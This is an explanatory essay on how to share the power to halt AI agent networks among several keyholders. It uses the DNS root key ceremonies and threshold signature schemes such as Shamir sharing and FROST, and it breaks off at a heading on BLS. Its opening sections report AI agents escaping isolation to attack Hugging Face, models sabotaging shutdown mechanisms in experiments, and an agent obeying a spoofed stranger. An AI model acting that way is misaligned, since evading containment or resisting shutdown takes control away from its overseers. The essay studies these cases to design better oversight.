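# Sharing the Power to Halt AI Agents: Threshold Signatures and Key Ceremonies

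## Halt authority and the risk of a single keyholder

Halt authority is the recognised power to order AI agents, or the systems they run on, to stop. An AI agent is software built around an AI model that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machines, distinguishes agents from chatbots by their direct access to tools. An agent can run code, change files, browse the web and call outside services, while a chatbot would only describe these actions. Agents that exchange messages, work or money form an agent network, which may include agents belonging to several owners.

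The power to stop such networks became a political subject in 2026. In July, as Perez recounts, some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test found a way to communicate with one another, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They reached the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. That month, members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, describe a kill switch as a means of rapidly interrupting an AI system, or restricting what it does, during a harmful incident. Some of the proposals they review would let government officials order the use of a kill switch. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, notes that experts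 are also debating who would decide when to use one.

### An example with seven keyholders

Suppose four companies run agents that arrange freight. A manufacturer's agents book shipments, a shipping line's agents sell space, a customs broker's agents file declarations and a bank's agents release payments. Each agent runs on a host, the ordinary program that passes information to the AI model and carries out the actions the model requests. The companies have agreed that every host will carry out a halt order, which is a signed message to stop some or all agents.

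Seven bodies can claim a say in that halt order: the four companies, the cloud provider whose machines run most of the hosts, a government regulator, and a university laboratory that studies agent failures. They are the prospective keyholders. A keyholder is a person or body that holds a share or credential needed to use the signing key.

A halt order has to be signed because an unsigned one could come from anybody. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on a stranger's instructions. The stranger had only changed a display name to match the owner's.

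### Four ways a single stop key fails

The simplest arrangement would give the only key to one person, such as the regulator's duty officer. This is fast and cheap, and it makes responsibility clear, but it can go wrong in four ways.

The officer may use the key wrongly. A bribe, a threat, a grudge or a forged incident report could lead the officer to sign a valid halt order, and freight would stop at all four companies. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that broader stops cause more damage and disruption, and McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns businesses that a shutdown could disrupt operations around the world. People will not always agree afterwards on whether a stop was wrongful. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez writes that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality,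 so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards; the company replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Worldwide access to the public model returned on July 1.

Someone who stole the key could issue orders indistinguishable from the officer's, and the officer might learn of the theft only when the agents stopped. If the same key also signs orders to resume, the thief could also cancel a genuine halt. Attackers have already targeted safety equipment. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. According to Perez, they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

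The key may be unavailable when somebody needs it because the officer is on a flight, is ill, or has lost the device that holds it. An officer who has the key at hand may still fail to act, as people have failed to stop simpler machines. At Davis station near Boston in February 2026, riders passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Trained professionals also hesitate. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which pilots broke off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules required it every time.

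Finally, the receivers may not act on a valid and timely order, because a network fault blocks the message, an engineer has switched off the check, or a company decides that stopping would cost too much. Perez stresses that control over agents is divided among the developer, the company deploying the agent and the infrastructure operator. Each can stop a part, and activity may continue elsewhere after one of them has acted. The agents may also interfere with a shutdown. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, which Perez reviews, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Those experiments used artificial dilemmas, while a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios put resistance to shutdown at roughly 16%. Even the lower figure is a good reason to address halt orders to the host rather than the model. A model's output has no effect until the host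 executes it, and the host is conventional software that people can stop by revoking a credential or cutting a connection.

Wrongful use and theft are both forms of capture, meaning control of the halt authority by people who would misuse it, whether by theft, collusion, deception or pressure. An unavailable key leads to paralysis, the failure to act when needed because too few keyholders can or will take part. An ignored order is a fault among the receivers, and no way of dividing the key will fix a host that never checks for orders.

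Protecting a halt key from capture can easily make a halt harder to carry out, and vice versa. If each of the seven bodies in the freight network held a full copy of the key, any one of them could halt the agents, but a thief would need to steal only the least protected copy. If all seven had to agree, a thief would have to defeat seven sets of defences, but a single absent or reluctant keyholder could keep dangerous agents running. Reluctance is likely, since four of the seven lose business whenever the network stops. A threshold rule, which requires at least k of the n keyholders to act together, allows options between these extremes, though choosing k takes some arithmetic.

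Transit authorities have faced the same trade-off with escalator stop buttons. Washington's authority left its buttons unpublicised because it feared pranksters would press them and injure riders, and it ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a passenger. After the death at Davis station, the Boston authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person that July, Perez reports, it was stopped within about two minutes. Whether to guard more against needless halts or against failures to halt depends on the harm each would do. A needless halt to freight bookings mostly wastes money. If the agents were running a chemical plant, an abrupt stop could release toxic gas, so a slower, more guarded halt authority would make more sense.

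### Keys, signatures and trust anchors

A digital signature depends on a pair of mathematically linked numbers. The signer keeps one, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key. A signing program combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If one character of the message changes, the check fails. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) describes working out the private key from the public one as infeasible in practice, though not strictly impossible. The longer a key stays in use, the longer attackers have to try.

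A valid signature on a halt order proves only that somebody able to use the private key signed exactly those words. The signer could be someone other than the duty officer, or the duty officer acting under duress or without good reason.

Organisations usually keep their most valuable keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and signs messages with it without revealing it. An intruder who takes over the computer attached to the HSM may be able to request signatures for as long as the access lasts, but cannot copy the key. An HSM protects well against copying but much less well against misuse, because it will sign for anyone who can unlock it. It also makes a key easier to lose, since the key cannot be recovered if the only HSM breaks and there is no backup.

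Each host needs to know in advance which public key to accept for halt orders. If an order could supply its own public key, a forger could create a new key pair, sign a false order with it and include the public key. The key that a host accepts in advance and uses to check everything else is its trust anchor. A signature cannot establish that the anchor itself should be trusted. *Root Zone Trust Anchor Publication* (2024), from the internet standards body IETF, places the reason for trusting an anchor outside the protocol. In practice, the reason is often that the key came with the software. Anyone who can rewrite a host's trust anchor can therefore appoint a new halt authority for that host, or leave it with none, without involving any of the seven keyholders.

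### The Domain Name System and its root key

The best-documented key of this kind belongs to the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A user's device normally sends its query to a resolver, a server that finds answers for many users. *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) uses this same name to describe a lookup. A resolver with no stored answers first queries the servers of the root, the top of the naming hierarchy, which refer it to the servers for .com. Those refer it to the servers for example.com, which supply the address. The resolver then stores the answer for a set time.

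In its original form the system gave a resolver no way to tell a genuine answer from a forged one. The DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add signatures. Each part of the hierarchy under one administration is called a zone, and the operator of a signed zone often uses two keys. The zone signing key (ZSK) signs most of the zone's records. The key signing key (KSK) signs only the zone's list of keys, and by doing so vouches for the ZSK. To check the address of example.com, a resolver works downwards:

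1. It starts from the public half of the root's KSK, which it already holds as its trust anchor, and checks the signature on the root's list of keys. That list contains the root's ZSK.
2. With the root's ZSK it checks a signed record containing a hash, or short fingerprint, of the KSK for .com.
3. It compares this fingerprint with the KSK that .com publishes, uses that key to check the .com list of keys, and uses the ZSK on that list to check a fingerprint of the KSK for example.com.
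4. It repeats the procedure for example.com and ends with the signature on the address itself.

This sequence of keys that authenticate other keys is called the chain of trust. If a signature fails verification, the resolver returns an error instead of an address. If a zone has no signatures, the resolver passes the answer on as it would have before DNSSEC. An agent host could not safely accept an unsigned halt order in the same way.

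The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the naming system, operates the root KSK, and the company Verisign operates the root ZSK, according to CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). The ZSK is used for routine signing, and Müller and colleagues report that its operators replace it every quarter. Resolvers do not need a new trust anchor when that happens, because the KSK signs each new ZSK. The KSK signs so little that it can stay offline. However, no higher key can sign its replacement, and APNIC gives this as the reason root KSKs stay in service for about eight years at a time.

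*Root KSK Rollover 2026*, an ICANN presentation (Arends, 2026), calls the root KSK the "single trust anchor" of DNSSEC. Resolvers worldwide start from this key, and a validating resolver that lacks the current one cannot check anything the root publishes. That makes it a fair model for a stop key on which many companies would rely. Its history is also long enough to learn from. *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, a page from the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which handles the root key for ICANN, lists three successive keys that have signed since 2010, the latest since 11 October 2026.

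Much of that history is public. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* leads to scripts, logs and photographs from the ceremonies where people use the key, and to the names of the outside volunteers who take part. Independent auditors have also examined the controls, and IANA (2026) announced the sixteenth consecutive audit without an exception. These audits test whether the operators followed their stated controls, which is weaker evidence of how well the controls would withstand a determined attacker, but no operator of AI agents has a comparable record.

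The root key's signatures, however, authorise normal operation rather than halt it, and they expire. If the keyholders could not meet for long enough, the last signatures would run out and validating resolvers would begin to reject the root's data, interrupting a service that people want. If the freight network's keyholders could not act, the agents that somebody is trying to stop would continue, because their hosts stop them only when a halt order arrives. The DNS arrangement is closer to an expiring permit, a short-lived signed permission that an agent needs to keep running.

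The timing also differs, because ICANN can schedule its ceremonies and fly people in, whereas an emergency halt might have to happen at three in the morning. The root key's record is therefore better evidence about resisting capture than about acting quickly. The receivers have different interests too. A company that runs a resolver wants correct signatures because its customers lose their connections without them, while the shipping line in the example loses bookings every time its hosts accept a valid halt order.

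## How the DNS root key is used: people, hardware and ceremony

IANA keeps the root KSK at two guarded sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About four times a year, people meet at one of them to sign the ZSKs that Verisign will use in the next quarter. They do this in a key ceremony, a scripted, witnessed and recorded event at which people create or use a critical key. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists 61 numbered ceremonies between June 2010 and April 2026.

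### The people and what they hold

An ICANN affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) manages the DNS root key using ICANN's facilities, property and staff, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020). PTI and ICANN appoint the people who run the ceremony and open the safes. The other essential participants, called Trusted Community Representatives, are volunteers from the technical community. Some are Crypto Officers, who take part whenever IANA uses the key. Others are Recovery Key Share Holders, who help only if IANA has to restore the key from a backup.

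According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, nobody directly affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign may become a representative. The seven officers for Culpeper come from Australia, Sweden, the Czech Republic, the United States, Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. This spread makes it harder for one employer or government to control three of them, but most have to travel a long way to Virginia. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), they have no contractual duty to make the trip. The same procedure sets the following numbers.

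| Role | How many people | What each person holds | Needed to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony Administrator | At least 2 per site | Guard key that fits every deposit box | 1 |
| Internal Witness | At least 2 per site | Right of entry, together with an administrator | 2 |
| Safe Security Controller 1 | 2 per site | Combination of the equipment safe | 1 |
| Safe Security Controller 2 | 2 per site | Combination of the credentials safe | 1 |
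| Crypto Officer | 7 per site | Key to one deposit box | 3 |
| System Administrator | At least 2 per site | Codes for the access control and alarm systems | 1 |
| Recovery Key Share Holder | 7 for both sites | One share of the key that encrypts the backups | 0 |

A signing ceremony therefore needs nine people. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) sets a lower minimum of seven people, from four roles, to reach and activate an HSM. The seven are one administrator, one witness, one controller for each of the two safes and three Crypto Officers. The signing procedure adds a second witness and a system administrator who can fix equipment.

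### From Verisign's request to the signed keys

1. **Request.** Verisign prepares a key signing request, a file containing the public keys for the coming quarter. It signs each set of keys in the file to prove that it holds the matching private key, and uploads the file to an IANA server. IANA's staff compute a hash of the file and confirm it with Verisign by telephone or another separate channel. They then carry the file to the ceremony on removable media, because the signing equipment has no network connection.

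2. **Entry.** An administrator and an internal witness enter the ceremony room together and escort the others in. The safe room is a cage that people can reach only from the ceremony room, and the administrator and witness must both be there whenever anyone is inside. Cameras record the visit, and the access system logs each entry.

3. **Safes.** One controller opens the equipment safe, which contains the HSMs. The safe also holds a laptop whose operating system comes on a DVD that nobody can overwrite, as CircleID describes. Another controller opens the credentials safe, which contains the officers' deposit boxes.

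4. **Deposit boxes.** Each box opens only with two keys, the administrator's guard key and the officer's own. Inside, in a numbered tamper-evident bag, lies the officer's credential for the HSM, such as a smartcard.

5. **Activation.** Three officers insert their credentials into the HSM one at a time, entering a PIN if the device asks for one. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN of every smartcard to 11223344. Since anybody can read that policy online, the PIN adds no secrecy, and the protection comes from controlling the cards. Three officers have to stay for as long as the HSM is active.

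6. **Checking.** The administrator loads Verisign's request, and the software checks its signatures. A Verisign representative whom the participants know can then read the hash aloud, in person or over a loudspeaker, while the room compares it with the hash of the loaded file. Alternatively, the software can trace the request to the one Verisign sent for the previous quarter.

7. **Signing.** The HSM signs nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day slot in the quarter. Each signature lasts 21 days, so it overlaps the next by about eleven. The administrator copies the signed response onto removable media, and three officers deactivate the HSM, preferably with credentials that nobody used to activate it. The volunteers suggested this as a way of testing cards that would otherwise sit idle.

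8. **Resealing and publication.** The participants seal the equipment and credentials in signed bags and return them to the safes. IANA sends the response to Verisign, which checks the signatures against the published trust anchor. IANA's staff review the logs, archive copies elsewhere, and post the video, software and script online.

Departures from the script are allowed if the witnesses see them and the administrator records them. The administrator decides what to do about a problem after consulting the internal witness.

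The ceremony must take place at least 33 days before the quarter begins. On 30 April 2026, for instance, the participants signed for the quarter starting on 1 July. Verisign can then publish the root for three months without asking the officers again.

### A whole key behind a quorum

Every HSM holds the whole signing key, and the three-of-seven rule controls access to it. The officers hold no part of the key, but their credentials authorize an HSM to sign with it. Anyone who extracted the key from a single HSM could sign without any officers. Under a threshold signature scheme, each keyholder would use a separate share of the key to help make the signature, and the whole key would never exist in one place.

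The officers leave their credentials at the site because IANA requires each site to store everything that people need to activate its HSMs. An officer takes home only the metal key to a box in ICANN's facility. Locks, cameras and the staff's respect for the rules keep the credentials apart from the HSMs well enough for routine work. However, ICANN can still recover a credential without its officer, and it has planned for this.

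The Recovery Key Share Holders have more control over their part. When IANA generates a KSK, it makes encrypted backups for both sites. On its older HSMs, a storage master key encrypts these backups. IANA splits that key into seven shares using secret sharing, a mathematical method that lets any five holders rebuild it. Each holder keeps a share in a bank deposit box or similar place, in a location they choose, and must prove once a year that they still have it. IANA's policy forbids any person or organisation from holding the complete master key while it protects a working KSK. A newer HSM model uses a domain key, which IANA also splits into seven shares, with five needed to rebuild it.

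To restore the root key, five share holders would also need an administrator, an internal witness and a controller to reach the encrypted backup. Requiring five share holders rather than three makes theft harder, and the stricter requirement is easier to accept for a rare repair than for a quarterly routine. A recovery is blocked if three share holders are absent, while a signing is blocked only if five officers are.

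### What the layers prevent

In the presentation *Root KSK Management in 2020*, Kim Davies (2020), speaking as head of IANA, explains that the design mainly aims to prevent undetected access to the key, because IANA can replace the key if it detects an intrusion. The numbered bags, logs, cameras and live audience all serve this aim. An intruder would have to defeat the recordings and then put everything back so that nobody would notice at the next ceremony.

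Detection is less useful when the first misuse does the damage. Someone who stole the root key would still have to get forged records to resolvers, and IANA could start replacing the key in the meantime. But a false halt order for the freight network would stop the agents as soon as their hosts received it, even if cameras had recorded the theft of the signing key.

A single insider can do little. An administrator needs a witness to enter the safe room, each controller knows one combination and needs an escort, and the system administrators who hold the alarm codes may not enter the safe room unescorted. Several insiders acting together are more dangerous. An administrator, a witness and the two controllers could open both safes, and with a drill they could also open three deposit boxes. They would leave broken locks, and the recordings would show them unless they tampered with those too.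 The need for the officers' keys would delay such a group and leave evidence of the break-in. IANA, however, puts the chance of a colluding group below one in a million.

The roles also prevent Verisign or ICANN from acting alone in normal operation. Verisign cannot approve its own keys, ICANN cannot activate an HSM without three outside officers, and nobody who helps control the KSK may also help control the ZSK. However, IANA selects the outside officers, and the Policy Management Authority, a committee of PTI and ICANN representatives, can amend the practice statement. The officers' independence therefore depends partly on the organisation they are meant to check.

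The quorum approves Verisign's keys but does not control the records that Verisign later signs with them. The hash check would detect a file altered between Verisign and the ceremony, but it would miss wrong keys in a file produced by Verisign's own system, because Verisign's representative would read out the matching hash. Keyholders for a halt authority would instead sign the order itself, and would have to judge quickly whether its contents were justified.

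### The jammed safe of February 2020

According to Davies, IANA always kept the day after a ceremony free in case of trouble, but in ten years it had solved every problem on the day of the ceremony. On 11 February 2020, the day before ceremony 40 in El Segundo, staff were replacing the lock on a safe when they found that the safe would not open. The lock indicated the right combination, but the bolt did not move.

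The staff could not see inside, so they had to guess at the cause. The controller might have forgotten the combination or mishandled the tricky dial, and locks of this kind impose increasingly long waits after failed attempts. The staff decided to have the safe drilled. A locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days getting through the lock assembly and triggered some of the safe's defences.

The ceremony took place on 16 February, four days late but still 45 days before the new signatures had to take effect. IANA also had a complete replica of the California site in Culpeper, Virginia, and Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, mentioned moving the ceremony there. But each officer serves only one site, so IANA would have had to gather three different officers in Virginia. The officers already in California had flights home, and the staff worried about finishing before those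 officers left.

This exception did not change the quorum, and three officers took part as usual. The procedure already allowed a safe to be forced open in front of an administrator and an internal witness. IANA had enough spare time in its schedule to keep the root working during the delay. If the freight network's only halt key had been in that safe, its agents would have kept running for four more days.

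### The ceremony without its officers

Ceremony 41 was due in Culpeper on 23 April 2020, and its purpose was to sign keys for July to September. By the end of March some participants had withdrawn and others had no flights. Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, told network operators that IANA did not have high confidence in reaching a normal quorum. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) set out four options, from the most to the least desirable:

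- **Option A:** hold the ceremony as planned.
- **Option B:** find another date on which all three of Culpeper's US-based officers could attend, which would leave nobody in reserve.
- **Option C:** hold the ceremony with staff from the Los Angeles area and no officers in the room.
- **Option D:** stop signing the root and persuade resolver operators around the world to switch off validation.

The board thought option D highly unlikely and expected it to carry a high risk of widespread outages. Doing nothing would have been worse, because validation would have started to fail in July.

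ICANN chose option C and moved the ceremony to El Segundo. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* reports that four of the seven officers sent their deposit box keys to Los Angeles, each to a different staff member. Only seven people were in the facility, all PTI or ICANN staff. The officers watched on a private video call and could interrupt, while the public watched a live stream. To keep the ceremony short, IANA postponed installing a new HSM and replacing two representatives.

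The HSM still received the credentials it required, and the four officers consented by sending their keys, but one organisation's staff then held everything needed to sign. An officer who objected on the call could have asked them to stop but could not have withheld a credential. Refusing to send a key might not have prevented the ceremony either. Davies says drilling the deposit boxes was one of the options IANA considered, and notes that staff had already drilled out the boxes of two representatives who had resigned.

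ICANN's board openly acknowledged that option C "breaches the standard expectations on participation in key ceremonies" and might reduce trust in ICANN's management of the key. To compensate, ICANN relied on an outside auditor, the live stream and full publication, which would have helped people discover misuse but could not have stopped it. In April 2020 ICANN gave up the independence of the people in the room to preserve availability. That was reasonable because the alternative was a worldwide failure within about ten weeks, and the task was routine, with a result outsiders could check.

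The way ICANN changed its rules is harder to recommend as a model. On 6 April, ten days before the board voted, the Policy Management Authority revised the procedures so that a disaster could justify departures from the usual controls. ICANN consulted the representatives, the auditor, Verisign and several technical mailing lists. It did not have to consult the public, and no outside body had to approve the change.

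### Signing nine months in advance

Ceremony 41 also produced signatures for three quarters. The last of them expired nearly a year after the ceremony, beyond the usual limit of 180 days. Signing ahead spared IANA from gathering people again in 2020, but it weakened the protection that quarterly signing provides. Olaf Kolkman, one of the Crypto Officers, told TechTarget that quarterly signing limits the exposure from a compromised ZSK to about 90 days.

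ICANN reduced the risk by holding back the later signatures and releasing them to Verisign one quarter at a time. Each signature was still valid for only 21 days, and a thief would have needed the matching private ZSK to use it. If someone had compromised that ZSK before its quarter began, ICANN could have withheld the signatures that approved it. The arrangement mainly reduced the officers' control. One ceremony replaced three, so they had two fewer chances to inspect the equipment, question the staff or refuse to take part.

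The exception also lasted longer than ICANN had first planned. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for 2021 Key Signing Key Ceremonies* (2020) extended it through 2021. Ceremony 42 in February 2021 produced another nine months of signatures, so two ceremonies covered eighteen months of root operation. ICANN resumed signing for one quarter at a time with ceremony 43 in October 2021.

### What the current emergency rules allow

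The experience of 2020 led to permanent rules. The latest version of IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) covers what happens if people are absent, the sites are lost, or the key is stolen or lost.

If the officers cannot attend and at least one site is open, the staff must first try to reschedule. If the current signatures would expire too soon, the staff may drill the deposit boxes, filming the event and writing attestations. If there is time, they should instead have the officers send their keys by courier in tamper-evident packaging. The staff must tell the officers that a ceremony is coming but do not need their agreement. If IANA expects a long disruption, it can again produce extra signatures in advance, with the approval of ICANN's and PTI's executives.

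If neither site is usable, IANA may generate a temporary KSK in an HSM elsewhere, sign Verisign's keys with it and publish it as a new trust anchor. Once a site reopens, IANA holds an extraordinary ceremony to create a proper replacement.

A compromised KSK must be replaced even if all the people and sites are available. The staff destroy the old key if they can, generate a new one in a different HSM and publish it. If the officers are absent and time is short, the staff may also drill the boxes in this case, and they create a temporary key to use until a full ceremony is possible. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) counts theft of the equipment as both a compromise and a loss, since the thief may gain a key that IANA can no longer access.

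If every HSM fails, the share holders and officers can rebuild the existing KSK from a backup. If the share holders are unavailable, IANA makes a temporary key without them. The five-of-seven rule therefore prevents fewer than five share holders from rebuilding the old key, but it doesn't prevent IANA from creating a new one.

In these emergencies, IANA requires the operator's managers, instead of the officers, to consent to any departure from the normal controls, and to document and announce it. This makes paralysis less likely, but it also lets the organisation that the officers normally restrain decide when conditions are bad enough to proceed without them. Outsiders can judge that decision only afterwards, so the filming and attestations matter a great deal.

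IANA also sets itself deadlines for an emergency. It must be able to publish an interim trust anchor within 48 hours, and if it has lost the old key, resolver operators get at least 30 days to install the new one. Those 32 days just fit within the 33 days of signatures that Verisign should still have if the loss is discovered at a ceremony.

If IANA uses a temporary key, resolver operators have a check on it, because the key has no effect on a resolver until its operator or software accepts it. They have no such check if the staff drill open the boxes and use the existing key. A resolver can't distinguish the resulting signature from one made at an ordinary ceremony, and only the record of the event shows that the officers were absent.

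If the freight network copied this arrangement and kept all seven credentials at the regulator's office, the regulator's staff could drill open the boxes and order the agents to halt without the other six keyholders, and the hosts would accept the order. To prevent this, each of the other six would need a share that the regulator could not get by opening a box in its own building.

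## Threshold signatures: signing without assembling the key

The mathematics for dividing a key into such shares is older than the DNS. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, this takes at least 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. Shamir replaced the padlocks with points on a curve, so each person needs only one number.

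### Shamir's secret sharing

Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola. To let any k keyholders recover a secret number, a dealer picks a random curve of degree k − 1 that passes through the secret at x = 0, and gives each keyholder the curve's height at a different x.

Suppose the secret is 11 and any three of five keyholders should be able to recover it. The dealer picks f(x) = 11 + 3x + 5x² and works modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. (Real systems use primes of about 76 digits.) For keyholder 1, f(1) = 19, which leaves a remainder of 2. Keyholders 1 to 5 receive the shares 2, 3, 14, 1 and 15.

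To recover the secret, three keyholders multiply each share by a weight and add the results. The weight of keyholder i, written λ_i, is the product of j / (j − i) over the other participants j, so it depends only on who takes part. For keyholders 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 3, −3 and 1, and the sum is 3·2 − 3·3 + 1·14 = 11. For keyholders 3, 4 and 5, the weights are 10, −15 and 6, and the sum is 215, which also equals 11 modulo 17.

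Two keyholders can't narrow down the secret, however much computing power they have. Keyholders 1 and 2 can work out that the secret equals the third share minus 3, but the third share could be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret could be too.

Splitting a key into shares protects it well in storage but not in use. Shamir imagined a company whose cheque-signing machine reads three executives' magnetic cards, rebuilds the signature key, signs, and destroys its copy of the key. Anyone who had tampered with the machine could keep that copy and sign cheques alone from then on. IANA accepts a similar risk when share holders rebuild the key to its backups, but they do so rarely and in a guarded room. The freight network's keyholders would be in different cities at three in the morning, and whoever controlled the computer that collected their shares could use the key alone, which splitting it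 was meant to prevent.

### Creating a key that nobody has held

The dealer is a second weak point, because the dealer knows the secret from the start and nobody can verify that it is later deleted. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), a specification for threshold signing also known as RFC 9591, requires users to trust the dealer to generate good random numbers, keep them confidential, and delete them afterwards.

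In distributed key generation, every keyholder acts as the dealer of one part of the key:

1. Each of the five keyholders picks a random curve. Suppose that their values at x = 0 are 4, 9, 1, 16 and 15.
2. Each keyholder privately sends every other keyholder the height of that curve at the recipient's own x.
3. Each keyholder adds up the five heights, including the one from their own curve. The total is their share.

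The shares lie on the sum of the five curves, whose value at x = 0 is 45, or 11 modulo 17. Nobody calculates that total, and nobody can as long as three of the five participants keep their numbers secret.

A dishonest keyholder could send heights that do not lie on one curve. Some groups would then be unable to sign, and they might discover this during an emergency. Public commitments prevent this. A commitment hides a number by using it as an exponent. In a small example, the participants could use powers of 8 modulo 103, which repeat every 17 exponents. Anyone can compute that 8¹¹ leaves a remainder of 23. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way to recover the exponent from the remainder on an ordinary computer. This is called the discrete logarithm problem.

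To commit to the curve 11 + 3x + 5x², a dealer would publish 8¹¹, 8³ and 8⁵ modulo 103, which are 23, 100 and 14. Keyholder 2, whose share is 3, checks that 8³ equals 23 × 100² × 14⁴ modulo 103. Both sides equal 100, so the share lies on the curve. In distributed key generation, every keyholder publishes such commitments and checks every height it receives. Multiplying the five keyholders' commitments to their curves' values at x = 0 gives the public key, 23, which the hosts install as their trust anchor.

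Each keyholder also has to prove knowledge of the number behind their commitment. Otherwise, the last one to publish could choose a commitment that cancels out the others and end up with the whole key. All the keyholders have to see the same commitments, too. Seven keyholders could check this by reading a hash aloud on a call, as Verisign's representative does at a root key ceremony.

### FROST, round by round

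FROST lets k keyholders make a Schnorr signature together. A single signer would start by drawing a secret random number r, called a nonce, and computing R = g^r, where g is a public starting number such as the 8 above. The signer then hashes R, the public key and the message to get a challenge c, computes z = r + c·s, where s is the private key, and publishes R and z. A receiver verifies the signature by checking that g^z equals R multiplied by the c-th power of the public key.

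The only operations this calculation applies to the private key are multiplication by a public number and addition. Each keyholder can therefore compute a part of z separately, using λ_i·s_i in place of s, and the parts add up to z.

FROST usually has a coordinator, who chooses the participants, relays their messages and adds up the results. The coordinator learns no secret. Connolly and colleagues designed the protocol to prevent forgery even if the coordinator and k − 1 keyholders are corrupt.

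In round one, each chosen keyholder draws two secret nonces, d_i and e_i, and sends the coordinator the commitments D_i = g^(d_i) and E_i = g^(e_i).

**Round two.** The coordinator sends every participant the halt order and the full list of commitments. Each keyholder then:

- calculates a binding factor ρ_i for every participant by hashing the public key, the order, the list and that participant's number;
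- multiplies together all the terms D_i × E_i^(ρ_i) to get R, and hashes R, the public key and the order to get c;
- computes the partial signature z_i = d_i + e_i·ρ_i + λ_i·s_i·c, sends it to the coordinator, and deletes the two nonces.

**Aggregation.** The coordinator adds the partial signatures to get z and checks the signature (R, z) against the public key before sending it to the hosts.

In the following example, keyholders 1, 2 and 3 use the shares from above, modulo 17. The example uses made-up values for the binding factors and the challenge, c = 5, which would normally come from the hash function.

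| Keyholder | d | e | ρ | d + e·ρ | λ·s | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 4 |

The partial signatures add up to 19, so z = 2. The combined nonces add up to 15, so R = 8¹⁵, which leaves 66. A host that knows only the public key 23 computes 8² = 64 and 66 × 23⁵, which also leaves 64, so it accepts the order. Nobody ever calculates 11. With the right settings, the signature passes the checks for Ed25519, a widely used signature type, so the freight companies' hosts would need no special software to verify it.

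The binding factor protects against an attack on earlier group versions of Schnorr, in which an attacker who opened many signing sessions at once could combine the responses into a signature on a message nobody had approved. In FROST, changing the message or any commitment changes every ρ, so responses from different sessions cannot be combined this way.

The nonces need as much care as the shares. If a keyholder used the same pair of nonces for three different orders, the coordinator would have three equations with three unknowns, d, e and s, and could solve for the share, s. This could happen by accident if an administrator restored a signing computer from a backup that still contained old nonces.

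Round one does not involve the message, so keyholders could deposit a supply of commitments in advance and have only one round to complete in an emergency. The original FROST design allowed this, but Connolly and colleagues leave it out of their specification. They also recommend that participants check what they are signing. For a halt order, each keyholder's own device should display the order and the list of agents it would stop, because a keyholder who signs whatever the coordinator sends adds no judgement to the decision.

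### Stalled signers and bad shares

FROST produces no signature unless every chosen participant finishes correctly. If keyholder 2 in the example had sent 10 instead of 9, z would have been 3, and the final check would have failed because 100 does not equal 64. The coordinator can then test each partial signature against that keyholder's own public key, which comes from the commitments made when the group created its key. This lets the coordinator identify whom to exclude from the next attempt, a property called identifiable abort.

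Silent keyholders are harder to deal with because FROST cannot distinguish a refusal from a dead battery, so the application has to decide how long to wait. If the freight network required signatures from four of seven keyholders, there would be 35 possible groups. With three keyholders silent, only one of those groups could sign, and a coordinator who tried groups at random could lose a lot of time.

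Connolly and colleagues mention ROAST, a 2022 protocol that wraps FROST and solves this problem. Its coordinator starts a session as soon as four keyholders have sent commitments. Anyone who returns a valid partial signature and a new commitment becomes available for another session, while anyone who stalls stays tied to the old one. Each failed session therefore ties up at least one uncooperative keyholder. A halt is possible only if at most three keyholders are uncooperative, so the fourth session succeeds at the latest.

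Neither protocol helps if the coordinator stalls. Any keyholder should therefore be able to start a session. Participants can also do without a coordinator by sending every message to everyone.

### BLS: one message from each keyholder

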